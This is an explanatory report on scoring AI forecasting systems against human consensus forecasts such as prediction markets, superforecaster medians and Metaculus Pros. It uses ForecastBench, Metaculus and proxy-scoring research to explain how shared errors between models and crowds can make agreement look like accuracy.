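# Correlated errors between AI forecasters and the human consensus they are scored against

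## What does it mean to score an AI forecaster against a human consensus?

An AI forecaster is a computer system, now usually built on a large language model, that estimates how likely a future event is. Researchers, companies and forecasting platforms test these systems on questions about elections, wars, prices or epidemics, and compare the results with those of people who forecast the same events. They often use a human consensus, which combines many people's forecasts on one question, either as a prediction market price or as a crowd aggregate such as a median.

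Language models are trained on much of the same public material that human forecasters read, and many models now search it as well. If a model and a crowd both pick up a mistaken story from that material, they will be wrong in the same direction, and a tester who compares them may mistake their agreement for accuracy. How serious this problem is depends on how the test uses the consensus.

### Questions and forecasts

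A binary forecasting question asks whether a stated event will happen by a stated date. Metaculus, an online platform where volunteers submit probabilities, gives the example of whether US unemployment would stay above 5% through November 2021. The rate fell below 5% before then, so the question resolved as No. To resolve a question, someone checks what happened against its written criteria and records the outcome as 1 for yes or 0 for no. Metaculus compares the criteria to a legal contract, because two careful readers who understand them differently are forecasting different events. If reports of what happened conflict, or a key assumption of the question fails, the administrators void the question and nobody receives a score.

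The simplest way to get a forecast from a language model is zero-shot prompting, in which the tester gives it the question and asks for a probability. A scratchpad prompt adds steps to work through first, such as rephrasing the question. Neither prompt includes recent news, so *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) also tested a version that did. A model wrote search queries for a news service, filtered the articles for relevance and summarised them, and the forecasting model received the summaries before answering. Adding news did not improve the forecasts of the models of 2024.

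Newer systems do much more of this work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) describes how the pipeline of one company, Cassi AI, breaks a question into sub-questions, searches for current material, discards what is old or irrelevant and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then analyses their reasoning and produces the final number. Developers call this scaffolding. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026) cites an estimate that scaffolding puts a system about nine months ahead of the bare model, and adds that several people in the field thought this too low. A model that can search the web may also find the market price for the question it is answering, which matters for any comparison with people.

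### Where the human number comes from

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that typically pay $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. Someone who thinks the event has an 80% chance has reason to buy at 70 cents, and such purchases push the price up. Once few traders expect to profit by buying or selling, the price is close to their combined estimate, so people read a price of 70 cents as a 70% chance.

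A prediction market's price is only a rough estimate of an event's probability. If a contract costs 95 cents and pays $1 in five years, even a trader who is certain of the event earns only about 1% a year, less than many savings accounts pay, and so has little reason to bid the price up. Trading fees also discourage traders from correcting prices near 0 and 1. Some buyers want insurance and knowingly overpay for it. In a market with few traders, a single large order can shift the price for days. Some platforms use play money, which gives people less reason to correct a price they think is wrong.

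A crowd aggregate combines people's forecasts without any trading. Metaculus asks its users for probabilities and takes a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. The usual argument for such aggregates is that people bring different information and biases, and the biases largely cancel. Metaculus says this holds "provided the whole group is not biased in the same way". That condition applies equally when one of the forecasters is a machine.

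Superforecasters are people selected for a strong record in forecasting tournaments. The term comes from research led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who also co-wrote *ForecastBench*. *ForecastBench* recruited 39 superforecasters and gave them nine days. Each started with 20 questions alone, and about halfway through they could all read and discuss one another's forecasts. Each question drew eight forecasts on average. The study also surveyed 500 members of the public, who had an hour to answer 20 questions each and gave about 49 answers per question. Each group's forecast was the median of its members' answers. In a headline about AI forecasting, "humans" can mean either of these groups or a busy market, and the three differ a good deal in accuracy.

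### Scores

The Brier score on one question is the squared difference between forecast and outcome, (f − o)². The log score, as used here, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better for both. Suppose forecaster A gives a 90% chance to an interest-rate cut in June and forecaster B gives 60%.

| | Forecast | Brier if yes | Log if yes | Brier if no | Log if no |
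|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.105 | 0.81 | 2.303 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.511 | 0.36 | 0.916 |

A does better on both scores if the cut comes, and B does better if it doesn't. The log score penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. A forecaster who gives 100% to an event that doesn't happen gets a Brier score of 1, the worst possible, and a log score of infinity. Most of the benchmarks discussed here average the Brier score over many questions, and a forecaster who answers 50% every time gets 0.25.

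Both scores are proper, which means that a forecaster who wants the best expected score should report what they really believe. Plain distance from the outcome lacks this property, as Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, point out. If an event has a 70% chance, an honest forecast of 0.7 will miss by 0.42 on average, while an exaggerated forecast of 1 will miss by only 0.30. Under the Brier score the exaggeration stops paying. For an event with true probability p, the expected score is

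p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

and the second term disappears only when f equals p. The first term is outcome noise, the unpredictability left even for a forecaster who knows the true probability. It can swamp everything else. With p at 0.7, a perfect forecaster averages 0.21 and one who always says 0.8 averages 0.22, so a real error of ten percentage points shows up as a difference of one hundredth.

Since March 2026, the ForecastBench leaderboard has shown the Brier Index, a rescaled Brier score equal to (1 − √Brier) × 100%. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 50%, and one with perfect foresight scores 100%. Kučinskas and colleagues first described the index as proper, like the Brier score, but withdrew the claim after readers objected. The distortion is small over hundreds of questions, and the index ranks forecasters in the same order as the average Brier score.

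A forecaster is calibrated if events they give an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Calibration alone is a modest achievement, because someone who knows that 10% of events of a certain kind happen can be calibrated by forecasting 10% for each one.

### Four uses of the consensus

ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, uses the human consensus in four ways. Every two weeks the Institute releases new questions whose answers nobody yet knows. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) says the gold standard for testing is to ask a forecaster open questions like these and score the predictions once the questions resolve. In tests on past events, the answer may have leaked into the model's training data or its search results.

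Since a redesign in October 2025, each round has had 250 market questions and 250 dataset questions. The market questions come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gives the example of whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. Software generates the dataset questions by filling templates from public data series. One asked whether riots in the Philippines over a 30-day period would exceed their recent average. Forecasters give one probability for a market question and up to eight for a dataset question, whose resolution dates range from a week to ten years away. The overall score weights the two types equally. Some market questions cover topics similar to those of dataset questions, such as commodity prices or casualty counts, but only market questions come with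 a running human consensus. Any confusion between agreeing with that consensus and being right will therefore come mostly from market questions.

The most familiar way to use a consensus is to compare its score with the AI's. On ForecastBench, the main comparison is with the superforecaster median, which had a Brier score of 0.096 in the first results, against 0.121 for the public median and 0.122 for the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The superforecasters made those forecasts in July 2024, and the benchmark was still using them two years later. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* objects that models now answer different questions, and that the superforecasters worked under severe time pressure and without teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a stake, and the point about teams is only partly fair given the discussion stage. But the Institute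 itself says that the comparison rests on a statistical extrapolation that weakens with time, and it planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. When the consensus is used only for comparison, both it and the model are scored against the outcome, so a model that repeats the crowd's mistakes is fully penalized for them.

That protection disappears when the consensus stands in for outcomes not yet known. The Mars question may stay open for years. In the original design, Karger and colleagues scored forecasts on open market questions by their squared distance from the platform's crowd forecast from the day before, then substituted the real outcome once the question resolved. They reasoned that crowd forecasts tend toward the truth as the resolution date approaches. Until the question resolves, a model that matches a crowd forecast of 10% gets a perfect score, whether or not 10% is sensible.

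Forecasters may also see the consensus before they answer. The question file for each round lists the market price on the day the Institute drew up the questions. ForecastBench calls this the freeze value, and this report calls it the supplied price when it appears in a prompt. The price is ten days old when forecasts are due, because the Institute draws up the questions ten days before the deadline and publishes them on the day of the deadline, according to *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds). Under the 2025 redesign, models on the Tournament leaderboard received the supplied price and models on the Baseline leaderboard did not. The superforecasters also received it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's published data, found the price attached to all 90 market questions in the human set and found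 that superforecasters referred to it in their written reasons. A forecaster who has seen the price is no longer an independent check on it, and some models simply submit it as their own forecast.

The consensus can also be used to measure how hard a question was. Forecasters who join ForecastBench at different times answer different questions, and an entrant who happened to get easy ones would look skilled on raw Brier scores. To adjust for difficulty on the Tournament leaderboard's market questions, the Institute takes the forecaster's squared error and subtracts the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due. An adjusted score of zero means the forecaster did as well as the price, and a negative score means they did better. On the 57 market questions from the superforecasters' round that had resolved by August 2026, Dominus calculated a raw score of 0.0830 for the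 superforecasters and 0.1003 for the market, which gives the superforecasters an adjusted score of −0.0173. Dataset questions have no market price, so a statistical model estimates their difficulty from the forecasters' own results.

This adjustment is sensible for ranking, but it penalizes a model only lightly for misses it shares with the market. If both assign a 70% probability to an event that does not happen, the model's raw score is a poor 0.49, but the question's difficulty is also 0.49, so the adjusted score is zero. The score is the same whether the market's estimate was reasonable but unlucky or based on bad information.

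A single test can use one market in several of these ways. On the Tournament leaderboard, a model may receive a market's price in its prompt and then be scored against a later price from the same market. The later price is more accurate. Across 3,175 resolved questions, Dominus found a Brier score of 0.0767 for the price on the due date and 0.0843 for the older price supplied in the prompt.

### One shared miss

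Suppose a model and a market both give a ceasefire by the end of March an 80% chance, and March ends without one. Each has a signed error (forecast minus outcome) of +0.8 and a Brier score of 0.64, so they appear to have made the same mistake.

If a model and a group of traders both give an event an 80% probability and it doesn't happen, they may have made no error. Events with a probability of 80% fail to happen one time in five, so if 80% was the best probability anyone could have given on the information available, the whole miss is outcome noise. But if the best available probability was 30%, and the model and the traders had both relied on the same hopeful press reports, then both forecasts shared an error of 50 percentage points. It takes many questions to tell these cases apart, because in both of them the record of this one question shows two forecasts of 80% and an outcome of 0.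 Of a hundred unrelated events that both put at 80%, between 72 and 88 should normally happen. If only 50 did, bad luck would be a very poor explanation.

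## How accurate are AI forecasters when scored against what happened?

By late 2026, the best AI forecasters were about as accurate as the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months. Most of the evidence comes from Metaculus and ForecastBench. On Metaculus, people and AI systems forecast the same questions at nearly the same time, while ForecastBench compares new AI forecasts with human forecasts from 2024. In 2025, people were still more accurate on both.

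### Professionals and bots on Metaculus

In Metaculus's FutureEval tournaments, a team of ten professional forecasters competes against a team of the ten best AI systems. Metaculus picks the professionals for their record on the platform and for explaining their forecasts clearly. In summer 2026 the professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The p-value was 0.935, which means two equally accurate teams would finish at least this far apart about 94% of the time by chance.

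The points depend on how much probability each team gave to what actually happened. On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is

100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ Pro team's probability)

where both probabilities are for the answer that turned out to be right. This is the difference between the two teams' log scores, multiplied by 100. Suppose the bots give an event a 70% chance and the Pros give it 75%. If it happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.70/0.75), or −6.9. If it doesn't, they score 100 × ln(0.30/0.25), or +18.2. When both teams give the same forecast the score is zero, even if the forecast was terrible.

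An average of −0.26 is tiny, equivalent to the bots assigning the right answer a 69.8% probability whenever the Pros assigned it 70%. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots' average was −20.03, equivalent to assigning 57% where the Pros assigned 70%.

| Season | Bot team's average score | Statistically significant lead for the Pros |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
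| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |

*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes the spring tournament, in which the bots answered 297 scored questions and the Pros answered a random 99 of them. Typical questions asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter, or whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before March 15. Metaculus chose the bot team by results on the questions the Pros did not answer, so a bot could not get onto the team by being lucky on the shared ones. It also hid the Pros' forecasts so the bots could not copy them. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

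Ninety-nine questions are too few to separate teams this close. The 95% confidence interval for the spring result ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the Pros may have been almost five points better, or the bots more than two points better. The interval was more than twice as wide a year earlier. The number of questions affects the width, but the interval probably also narrowed because the two teams' forecasts had moved closer together. The score is the logarithm of a ratio, and it varies less from question to question when the ratio stays near one. If so, the bots became more accurate and more like the Pros at the same time.

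The best individual people still have a small lead. When Wilson ranked Pros and bots individually for summer 2026, Pros took the first four places and six of the first ten, down from nine of the first ten in the spring. Individual rankings are noisier than the team comparison, because with more entrants, luck is more likely to put one of them in the wrong place.

Bots did better in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest of about fifty questions that people and bots can both enter. In spring 2026 people came first and second, and a bot from Preseen, a forecasting company, came third. In July, Astral Codex Ten reported that Metaculus forecasters gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup. A table in de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) shows that by August 20 a bot called laertes was leading with 661 points, ahead of the best human with 621. De Neufville works with Preseen,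 and had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. AI systems took the top two places when the Cup ended in September, the first time an AI had won, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026).

The Cup is weaker evidence than the team comparison. More than a thousand people entered in the spring, and there were only about fifty questions, so winning took luck as well as skill. The top ranks also change a lot from season to season. Partway through the summer Cup, Astral Codex Ten found that only two of the people and two of the bots from the spring top ten were in the top ten again.

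### The parity announcement

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems on ForecastBench were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The highest-ranked came from Cassi AI, and the others from xAI and Google DeepMind. The Institute tested this with a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the existing questions and recalculates the gap between two forecasters to see how much it depends on which questions were included. Under the null hypothesis that the AI and the superforecasters were equally accurate, the one-sided p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, so a gap like the observed one would be common between equally accurate forecasters. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's two submissions and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's.

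A high p-value means only that the test did not detect a difference, not that the difference is small. A test with few questions will miss differences that matter. Suppose the gap between two forecasters' squared errors varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.15. Over 100 independent questions, the average gap then has a standard error of 0.015, and the test would usually miss a real difference of 0.01 or even 0.02. To establish parity, the Institute would need a confidence interval for the average gap whose ends are both close to zero. The Institute itself says only that many of the confidence intervals overlap substantially, and that the results fit parity better than they fit AI being ahead.

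Cassi's system and one anonymous entry ranked above the superforecaster median on market questions. The Forecasting Research Institute considers this more significant than the results on dataset questions, where AI systems had caught up in May. Forecasters can do well on dataset questions by looking up figures and working out how often something has happened before, which language models are good at. Market questions more often require judgment about one-off events.

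The superforecasters had quickly lost their lead on market questions. In April, Good Judgment still reported a Brier Index of 80.3 for them and 75.8 for the nearest AI (Brier scores of about 0.039 and 0.059). Cassi says it had improved how its system gathers and combines information since January, but new results also came in over those months, and it is hard to say how much each contributed to the change.

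ForecastBench also has a preliminary leaderboard, where 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters in July. It covers only dataset questions, and a system appears there once at least 225 of them have resolved, typically about ten days after submission. Good Judgment warned in April against relying on it. Four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters there in March, but three of them had dropped below by mid-April. The Institute says its own analysis shows that early rankings are fairly stable. Chance is also a less likely explanation for 17 systems ranking above the superforecasters than for four, although the 17 results are not all independent, since three came from one company, Torchcast.

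Nine months before the announcement, the superforecasters had a clear lead. Bastani and colleagues reported in October 2025 that the superforecasters had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081, while the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. These scores were 68% and 60% lower than the score for always answering 50%. GPT-4.5 did as well as it did partly because it repeated the market prices in its prompt. The public's median forecast had fallen from second place a year earlier to 22nd.

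Bastani and colleagues also estimated that the best models were improving by 0.016 Brier points a year. They extended the trend linearly and projected parity for November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The announcement came a few months before the projected date. But the models in the October 2025 results had no access to news, whereas Cassi's system searches for current information and combines several models. Comparing the two results therefore does not measure how much the underlying models improved.

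### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment replied to the announcement in *Not So Fast*, objecting first to the age of the human forecasts. The superforecasters never answered the questions put to the AI systems of 2026, so ForecastBench has to compare the two indirectly. On dataset questions, it does this through models that took part in between. If the superforecasters beat an old model by 0.03 in 2024, and a new system beats the same model by 0.03 in 2026, the method rates the superforecasters and the new system as equal.

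That is reasonable as long as the old model stays equally good. But without access to news, a model's information about current events gets more out of date every month. By 2026 the superforecasters might have beaten it by 0.04, in which case the new system is worse than they are and the method fails to detect this. ForecastBench limits this problem by including the current value of the relevant statistic in each dataset question. On market questions, the new system and the superforecasters are compared through the market price, and the bias could go the other way. If markets have become more accurate since 2024, it takes more skill to do as well against them as the superforecasters did.

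The Forecasting Research Institute's answer is the new superforecaster round, but no results seem to have appeared by early December. Good Judgment expects little from the round if its design stays the same.

Good Judgment objects that the superforecasters in ForecastBench worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts. It says discussion and updating are essential to how superforecasters work. It cites randomized trials from the Good Judgment Project, the research programme in which superforecasters first became known, that found teams more accurate than individuals. It adds that its own basic service puts at least 16 superforecasters on a question and assigns people to criticise the forecast, while ForecastBench averaged about eight superforecasters per question. "Mostly alone" is an exaggeration, since ForecastBench included a discussion stage, but its superforecasters could not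 revise their forecasts as news came in over the following months. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, does not seem to have replied publicly on either teamwork or updating.

The Metaculus results partly answer this objection. The Pros can see one another's forecasts and discuss each question in the comments, and they have three days for each one, but they still only tied with the bots in 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* cited Metaculus as support because the Pros had won every quarterly comparison "by a large margin". That was true of the 2025 results, but not of the spring and summer 2026 results that Metaculus published afterwards. FutureEval scores the forecasts that stand when a question closes, so updating over weeks or months remains untested.

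Good Judgment also objects to the choice of questions. The Institute's own examples of market questions include whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. People can answer both largely from sports or climate data, so Good Judgment regards them as dataset questions. The Institute agrees that AI may have an advantage on such questions, and says only that market questions "often" require judgment about new situations. A breakdown of Cassi's market results by topic would show whether its lead depends on the data-heavy questions. Good Judgment also complains that developers now know the templates and data sources for the dataset questions and can tune their systems to them, whereas the superforecasters saw the questions for the first time. The Institute planned to update its dataset questions in autumn 2026, which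 may help.

Some superforecasters have also raised the number of attempts as a problem. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes one who told an Institute survey that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance". By August 11, 2026, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters, according to Dominus. If twenty of them were as good as the superforecasters, about ten would rank above the superforecasters by luck. One system's lead is therefore weak evidence that it forecasts better than they do. The objection is less serious for the claim that AI systems match superforecasters, since all twenty in this example do, but a slightly weaker system could also score as well by luck. Metaculus avoids the problem by choosing its bot team on one set of questions and testing it on another.

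A tie could also mean that forecasts can't get much better. Astral Codex Ten cites an argument by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that geopolitical events are so unpredictable that trained people already forecast them about as well as possible. If so, AI systems would match the best people and then stop improving. The Institute thinks forecasts can still become more accurate than the superforecasters' on ForecastBench. The results so far fit both views, and only further improvement, or a long period without any, will distinguish between them.

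### Why timing decides many comparisons

A forecaster who answers later has more information, and even a short delay can improve a score noticeably. In Dominus's figures for ForecastBench, ten more days of news improved the market price's Brier score by 0.0076, which is more than a third of the 0.02 gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters in October 2025.

The effect is largest for models that cannot search for news. Suppose a model's training data end in January, and in June someone asks it whether a strike will be over by August. Traders in June have read five months of news that the model has never seen. If the June price is more accurate, that is very little evidence that the traders reason better. A time-matched baseline uses the market price from the end of January, when the traders and the model had roughly the same information. Platforms such as Manifold keep a history of their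 prices, so a tester can look up the January price.

Time-matching only works for questions whose market already existed in January, which rules out anything that arose later. Developers often give only an approximate end date for the training data, and if the data includes later articles, the model has an unfair advantage over the January price. The comparison is also of limited use to someone who needs a forecast in June, because the June price may well be more accurate than the model, even if the model would have beaten the market in January.

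*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi et al., 2024) tested a system that could search news articles, but only those published before a chosen date, and compared its forecasts with the crowd's on that date. The system had an average Brier score of 0.179, and the crowd had 0.149. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger et al., 2024) took the median forecast of twelve language models and found no significant difference from a crowd of 925 people, but with 31 questions, only a large difference would have shown up.

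Metaculus matches the timing of the bots' and Pros' forecasts closely but not exactly. In the spring tournament, the Pros had three days for each question, and the bots forecast during the last 90 minutes of that period. A Pro who answered on the first day and did not update the forecast had older news than the bots. The scores are close enough that this could affect which side comes out ahead.

Timing also determines which questions are scored. ForecastBench puts a system on its main leaderboard 50 days after submission, and the Good Judgment analysis from April found that the questions resolved so far were mostly those with short horizons. The Mars question can resolve before 2030 only if someone gets there. Questions of this kind that resolve early are therefore disproportionately yeses, which favours forecasters who expect a lot to happen. FutureEval's questions all resolve within a few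 months, so neither project yet provides much evidence about forecasts several years ahead.

There is also less evidence on unusual questions. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, says that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions, and asks how far this extends to other kinds. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if the Democrats won the next election. Progress in AI itself has been hard for both people and AI to predict. In summer 2026, the top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would by the end of the year solve a Millennium Problem, one of a short list of famous open problems in mathematics, and AI did solve one. Events with a 5% chance do sometimes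 happen, but Alexander says that both groups have underestimated AI progress every year.

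## When does agreement with the consensus mislead us about accuracy?

In summer 2026, AI systems gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year, and the best human forecasters gave nearly the same estimate. Scoring the AI systems by their distance from the human forecast would have shown almost no error, even if 5% was a bad estimate, because people and AI systems would have made the same mistake.

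### What distance from the consensus measures

Let q be the best available probability on a question, and write the two forecasts as

consensus = q + s + u

model = q + s + v

Here s is the shared error, perhaps from an optimistic press report that both the traders and the model relied on. The crowd's private error is u, which might come from one large order in a market with few traders. The model's private error is v, which might come from misreading the question's criteria. To keep the calculations simple, we assume that s, u and v each average zero over many questions and are unrelated to one another. This cannot be exactly true, because a forecast for an event with a 2% chance can be too high by much more than it can be too low.

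Subtracting the consensus from the model's forecast leaves v − u, so the shared error cancels. Writing var(u) for the variance of u, which is the average of u², gives

expected squared distance from the consensus = var(u) + var(v)

The model's excess error, the amount by which its expected Brier score exceeds outcome noise, is

excess error = var(s) + var(v)

When a model and the consensus share no error, their agreement is excellent evidence of the model's accuracy. A model whose average squared distance from the consensus is 0.005 has an excess error of at most 0.005 in that case. The excess error can be much larger at the same distance if they do share error.

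An AI forecaster's errors show up in a comparison with the consensus when the consensus does not share them. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025) describes a small language model that was asked whether a ceasefire between Israel and Iran would break by July 11. Another AI system had summarised the news for it and wrongly concluded that strikes had already broken the ceasefire. The model answered 100%, while the market price was 0.6%. The gap was this large because the traders had not relied on that summary. If the newspapers they read had made the same false claim, the price would probably have been high too, and the gap much smaller.

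### How a worse forecaster can look better

Suppose the shared error is typically 10 percentage points, and the private errors of the model and the crowd are 5 points each. Then var(s) is 0.01, and var(u) and var(v) are each 0.0025. A rival forecaster uses different sources, such as local reporting that few others read. Its errors are typically 8 points (a variance of 0.0064) and are unrelated to everyone else's.

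| Forecaster | Expected squared distance from the consensus | Excess error |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.0050 | 0.0125 |
| Rival | 0.0189 | 0.0064 |
| Someone who always gives q | 0.0125 | 0 |
| Someone who copies the consensus | 0 | 0.0125 |

Measured by distance from the consensus, the model looks almost four times as good as the rival, although its excess error is about twice the rival's. The rival's distance includes all of the consensus's error as well as the rival's own. Even a forecaster who always gave the right probability would look worse than the model.

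To see when this happens in general, call the variance of the rival's error var(w). The model is closer to the consensus if var(v) < var(s) + var(w), and it is less accurate if var(s) + var(v) > var(w). Both are true when

|var(w) − var(v)| < var(s)

The ranking reverses whenever the rival's error variance and the model's private error variance differ by less than the variance of the shared error. In the example they differ by 0.0039, well below the shared error's variance of 0.01. The condition doesn't depend on the crowd's private error, u. Recruiting more people may average away much of u, but it doesn't reduce the error they all share.

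Asking more questions doesn't help either. Suppose q is 0.7 on every question and the errors are normally distributed. If the tester scores by distance from the consensus, the model's false lead over the rival will typically reach two standard errors, and so look statistically significant, after about 16 questions. If the tester scores against outcomes, the rival's real lead will take about 1,750 questions to reach that level, because outcomes are noisy.

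Distance from the consensus ranks forecasters correctly if they share the crowd's errors equally. If two models have the full shared error s, the one with the smaller private error is both closer to the consensus and more accurate. Two versions of the same company's model may share the crowd's errors almost equally. A language model and a statistical model fitted to casualty counts probably don't, and the comparison will favour whichever shares more of the crowd's errors. The forecasts alone don't show how much each model shares, because estimating s requires outcomes.

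### What agreement does guarantee

If the accuracy of the consensus is known, agreement with it limits how bad a model can be. On any set of resolved questions,

√(model's Brier score) ≤ √(consensus's Brier score) + root mean squared distance between them

With 100 questions, the model's forecasts, the consensus and the outcomes are three points in a 100-dimensional space. By the triangle inequality, the distance from the model's forecasts to the outcomes is at most the distance from the forecasts to the consensus plus the distance from the consensus to the outcomes. This bound needs no assumption about shared error, because the consensus's Brier score already includes any error the two share.

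If a consensus has a Brier score of 0.08, close to the 0.0767 that Dominus found for market prices on ForecastBench, and a model's forecasts are a root mean squared distance of 0.05 from it, the model's own Brier score must be between (√0.08 − 0.05)² = 0.054 and (√0.08 + 0.05)² = 0.111. This range is nearly three times the gap of 0.02 between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters in 2025, so these limits are enough to rule out a terrible model but too wide to be much use for ranking good ones.

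The upper limit is also pessimistic, because the model would reach it only by departing from the consensus in the wrong direction on every question, and by more where the consensus was further off. If its departures are uncorrelated with the consensus's errors, its Brier score is about the consensus's score plus the mean squared departure, or 0.08 + 0.0025 = 0.0825.

Once the questions have resolved, a tester can score the model directly. The bound is more useful for open questions of a kind that the consensus has forecast well in the past, though the tester has to assume that the consensus will be about as accurate again. The bound also applies only to averages. A root mean squared distance of 0.05 could mean a gap of 5 percentage points on every question, or perfect agreement on 99 questions and a gap of 50 points on the hundredth.

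The bound does not apply to subjects without a consensus. Suppose a model stays within 5 points of the markets on elections, and a company wants to use it to estimate how likely a supplier is to go bankrupt. No market covers the supplier, so neither number on the right-hand side of the bound exists. The model may have stayed close to the election markets because it had read their prices, or news stories that quoted them, and there are no such prices for the supplier. It might still forecast the bankruptcy well, but its agreement with election markets is poor evidence that it will.

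### When a proxy can replace the outcome

Some testers can't wait for outcomes. An intelligence agency may want to hire good forecasters now, to take an example from Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*. They worked out when a tester can score forecasts against a proxy, a number that stands in for the outcome. If the penalty is the squared difference between the forecast f and the proxy, its expected value is

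(f − average value of the proxy)² + variance of the proxy

The proxy's variance worsens every forecaster's expected score by the same amount, so the best forecast is the proxy's average value. The score is proper exactly when that average equals the event's true probability. Witkowski and colleagues call such a proxy unbiased. The outcome itself is an unbiased proxy, though a very noisy one, since it is always 0 or 1.

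In the example above, the consensus is also unbiased, because s and u average zero, yet the ranking reverses because another assumption fails. Witkowski and colleagues suppose that the forecaster knows how the proxy behaves on average but "nothing about its realization", its actual value on the question. But a model given the same press reports as the crowd has information about that value. When the reports push the consensus too high, they also push the model's forecast up, which improves its score. A good proxy must therefore be right on average and have errors unrelated to those of the forecasters it is used to score.

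Witkowski and colleagues concede that any proxy made from a crowd's forecasts will be slightly biased in practice. They add that forecasters would have to know the bias to exploit it, which they think is perhaps unlikely. That is reasonable for people trying to game a tournament, but a language model can benefit from the bias without knowing about it, by having learned from the same material as the crowd.

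One study tested a proxy on data from the Good Judgment Project, using 98 questions from 2013 and 2014 and 426 forecasters. The proxy was the average forecast pushed away from 50%, so that an average of 70% became 84%. The study explains the adjustment with a coin that is equally likely to be one that comes up heads 80% of the time or one that does so 20% of the time. Two people each flip it once in private and see heads, and each correctly gives the next flip a 68% chance of heads. Together they have seen two heads, which makes the chance about 76%. But if they had both watched the same flip, the chance would still be 68%, because their agreement would add no information.

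Witkowski and colleagues checked how often each scoring method identified the better forecaster in 210 pairs. With 30 questions, they estimate that scoring against outcomes did so 82% of the time and scoring against the proxy 73%. Guessing would be right half the time, so the proxy's improvement over guessing was about 70% as large as that of outcomes. With four questions or fewer, the proxy did slightly better than outcomes because it is less noisy. Its accuracy improved less with additional questions, which Witkowski and colleagues take as a sign that the proxy was not perfectly unbiased.

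One of their results supports scoring open questions this way. Proxy scores on 30 questions were right 71% of the time in predicting who would do better once those questions resolved. Scores from real outcomes on 30 other questions predicted this equally well. But all the forecasters in this test were people in the same project, who probably shared the crowd's errors to a similar degree. Those conditions favour proxy scoring, so the results may not hold when comparing a person with a language model.

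Levy used market prices as a proxy to train models as well as to test them, because outcomes are noisy. Levy first studied this noise with school maths problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. In some training runs, Levy treated the answer as a percentage chance and rewarded the model according to a random draw with that chance. Models trained on the draws got about 65% of the problems right on average, compared with 75% for a model trained on the answers themselves. Levy then trained small models on 512 of the busiest markets on Polymarket, treating each price as the true probability.

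After training, a model with 1.5 billion parameters made forecasts closer to market prices than the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. Its average cross-entropy was 0.415, against 0.62 for Claude. Cross-entropy here is the log score with the market price in place of the outcome, so lower is better. This shows that a small model can learn to closely match market prices, but not that it forecasts better than Claude, because both the training and the test rewarded matching the market's errors as well as its knowledge. Levy also tried training on real outcomes, but the models ended up answering 50% to every question. In a note added in October 2026, Levy says a flaw in the training method weakens the results based on outcomes.

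### Scoring forecasters against one another

Some questions can never be resolved, such as how many Americans would have died of COVID-19 under a policy the government didn't adopt. For such questions, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Reciprocal Scoring* to split good forecasters into separate groups and pay each person for coming close to the other group's median. Ezra Karger, who later co-wrote *ForecastBench*, also recommended the method for questions about human extinction in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, written with Atanasov and Tetlock, as a supplement to ordinary accuracy scores.

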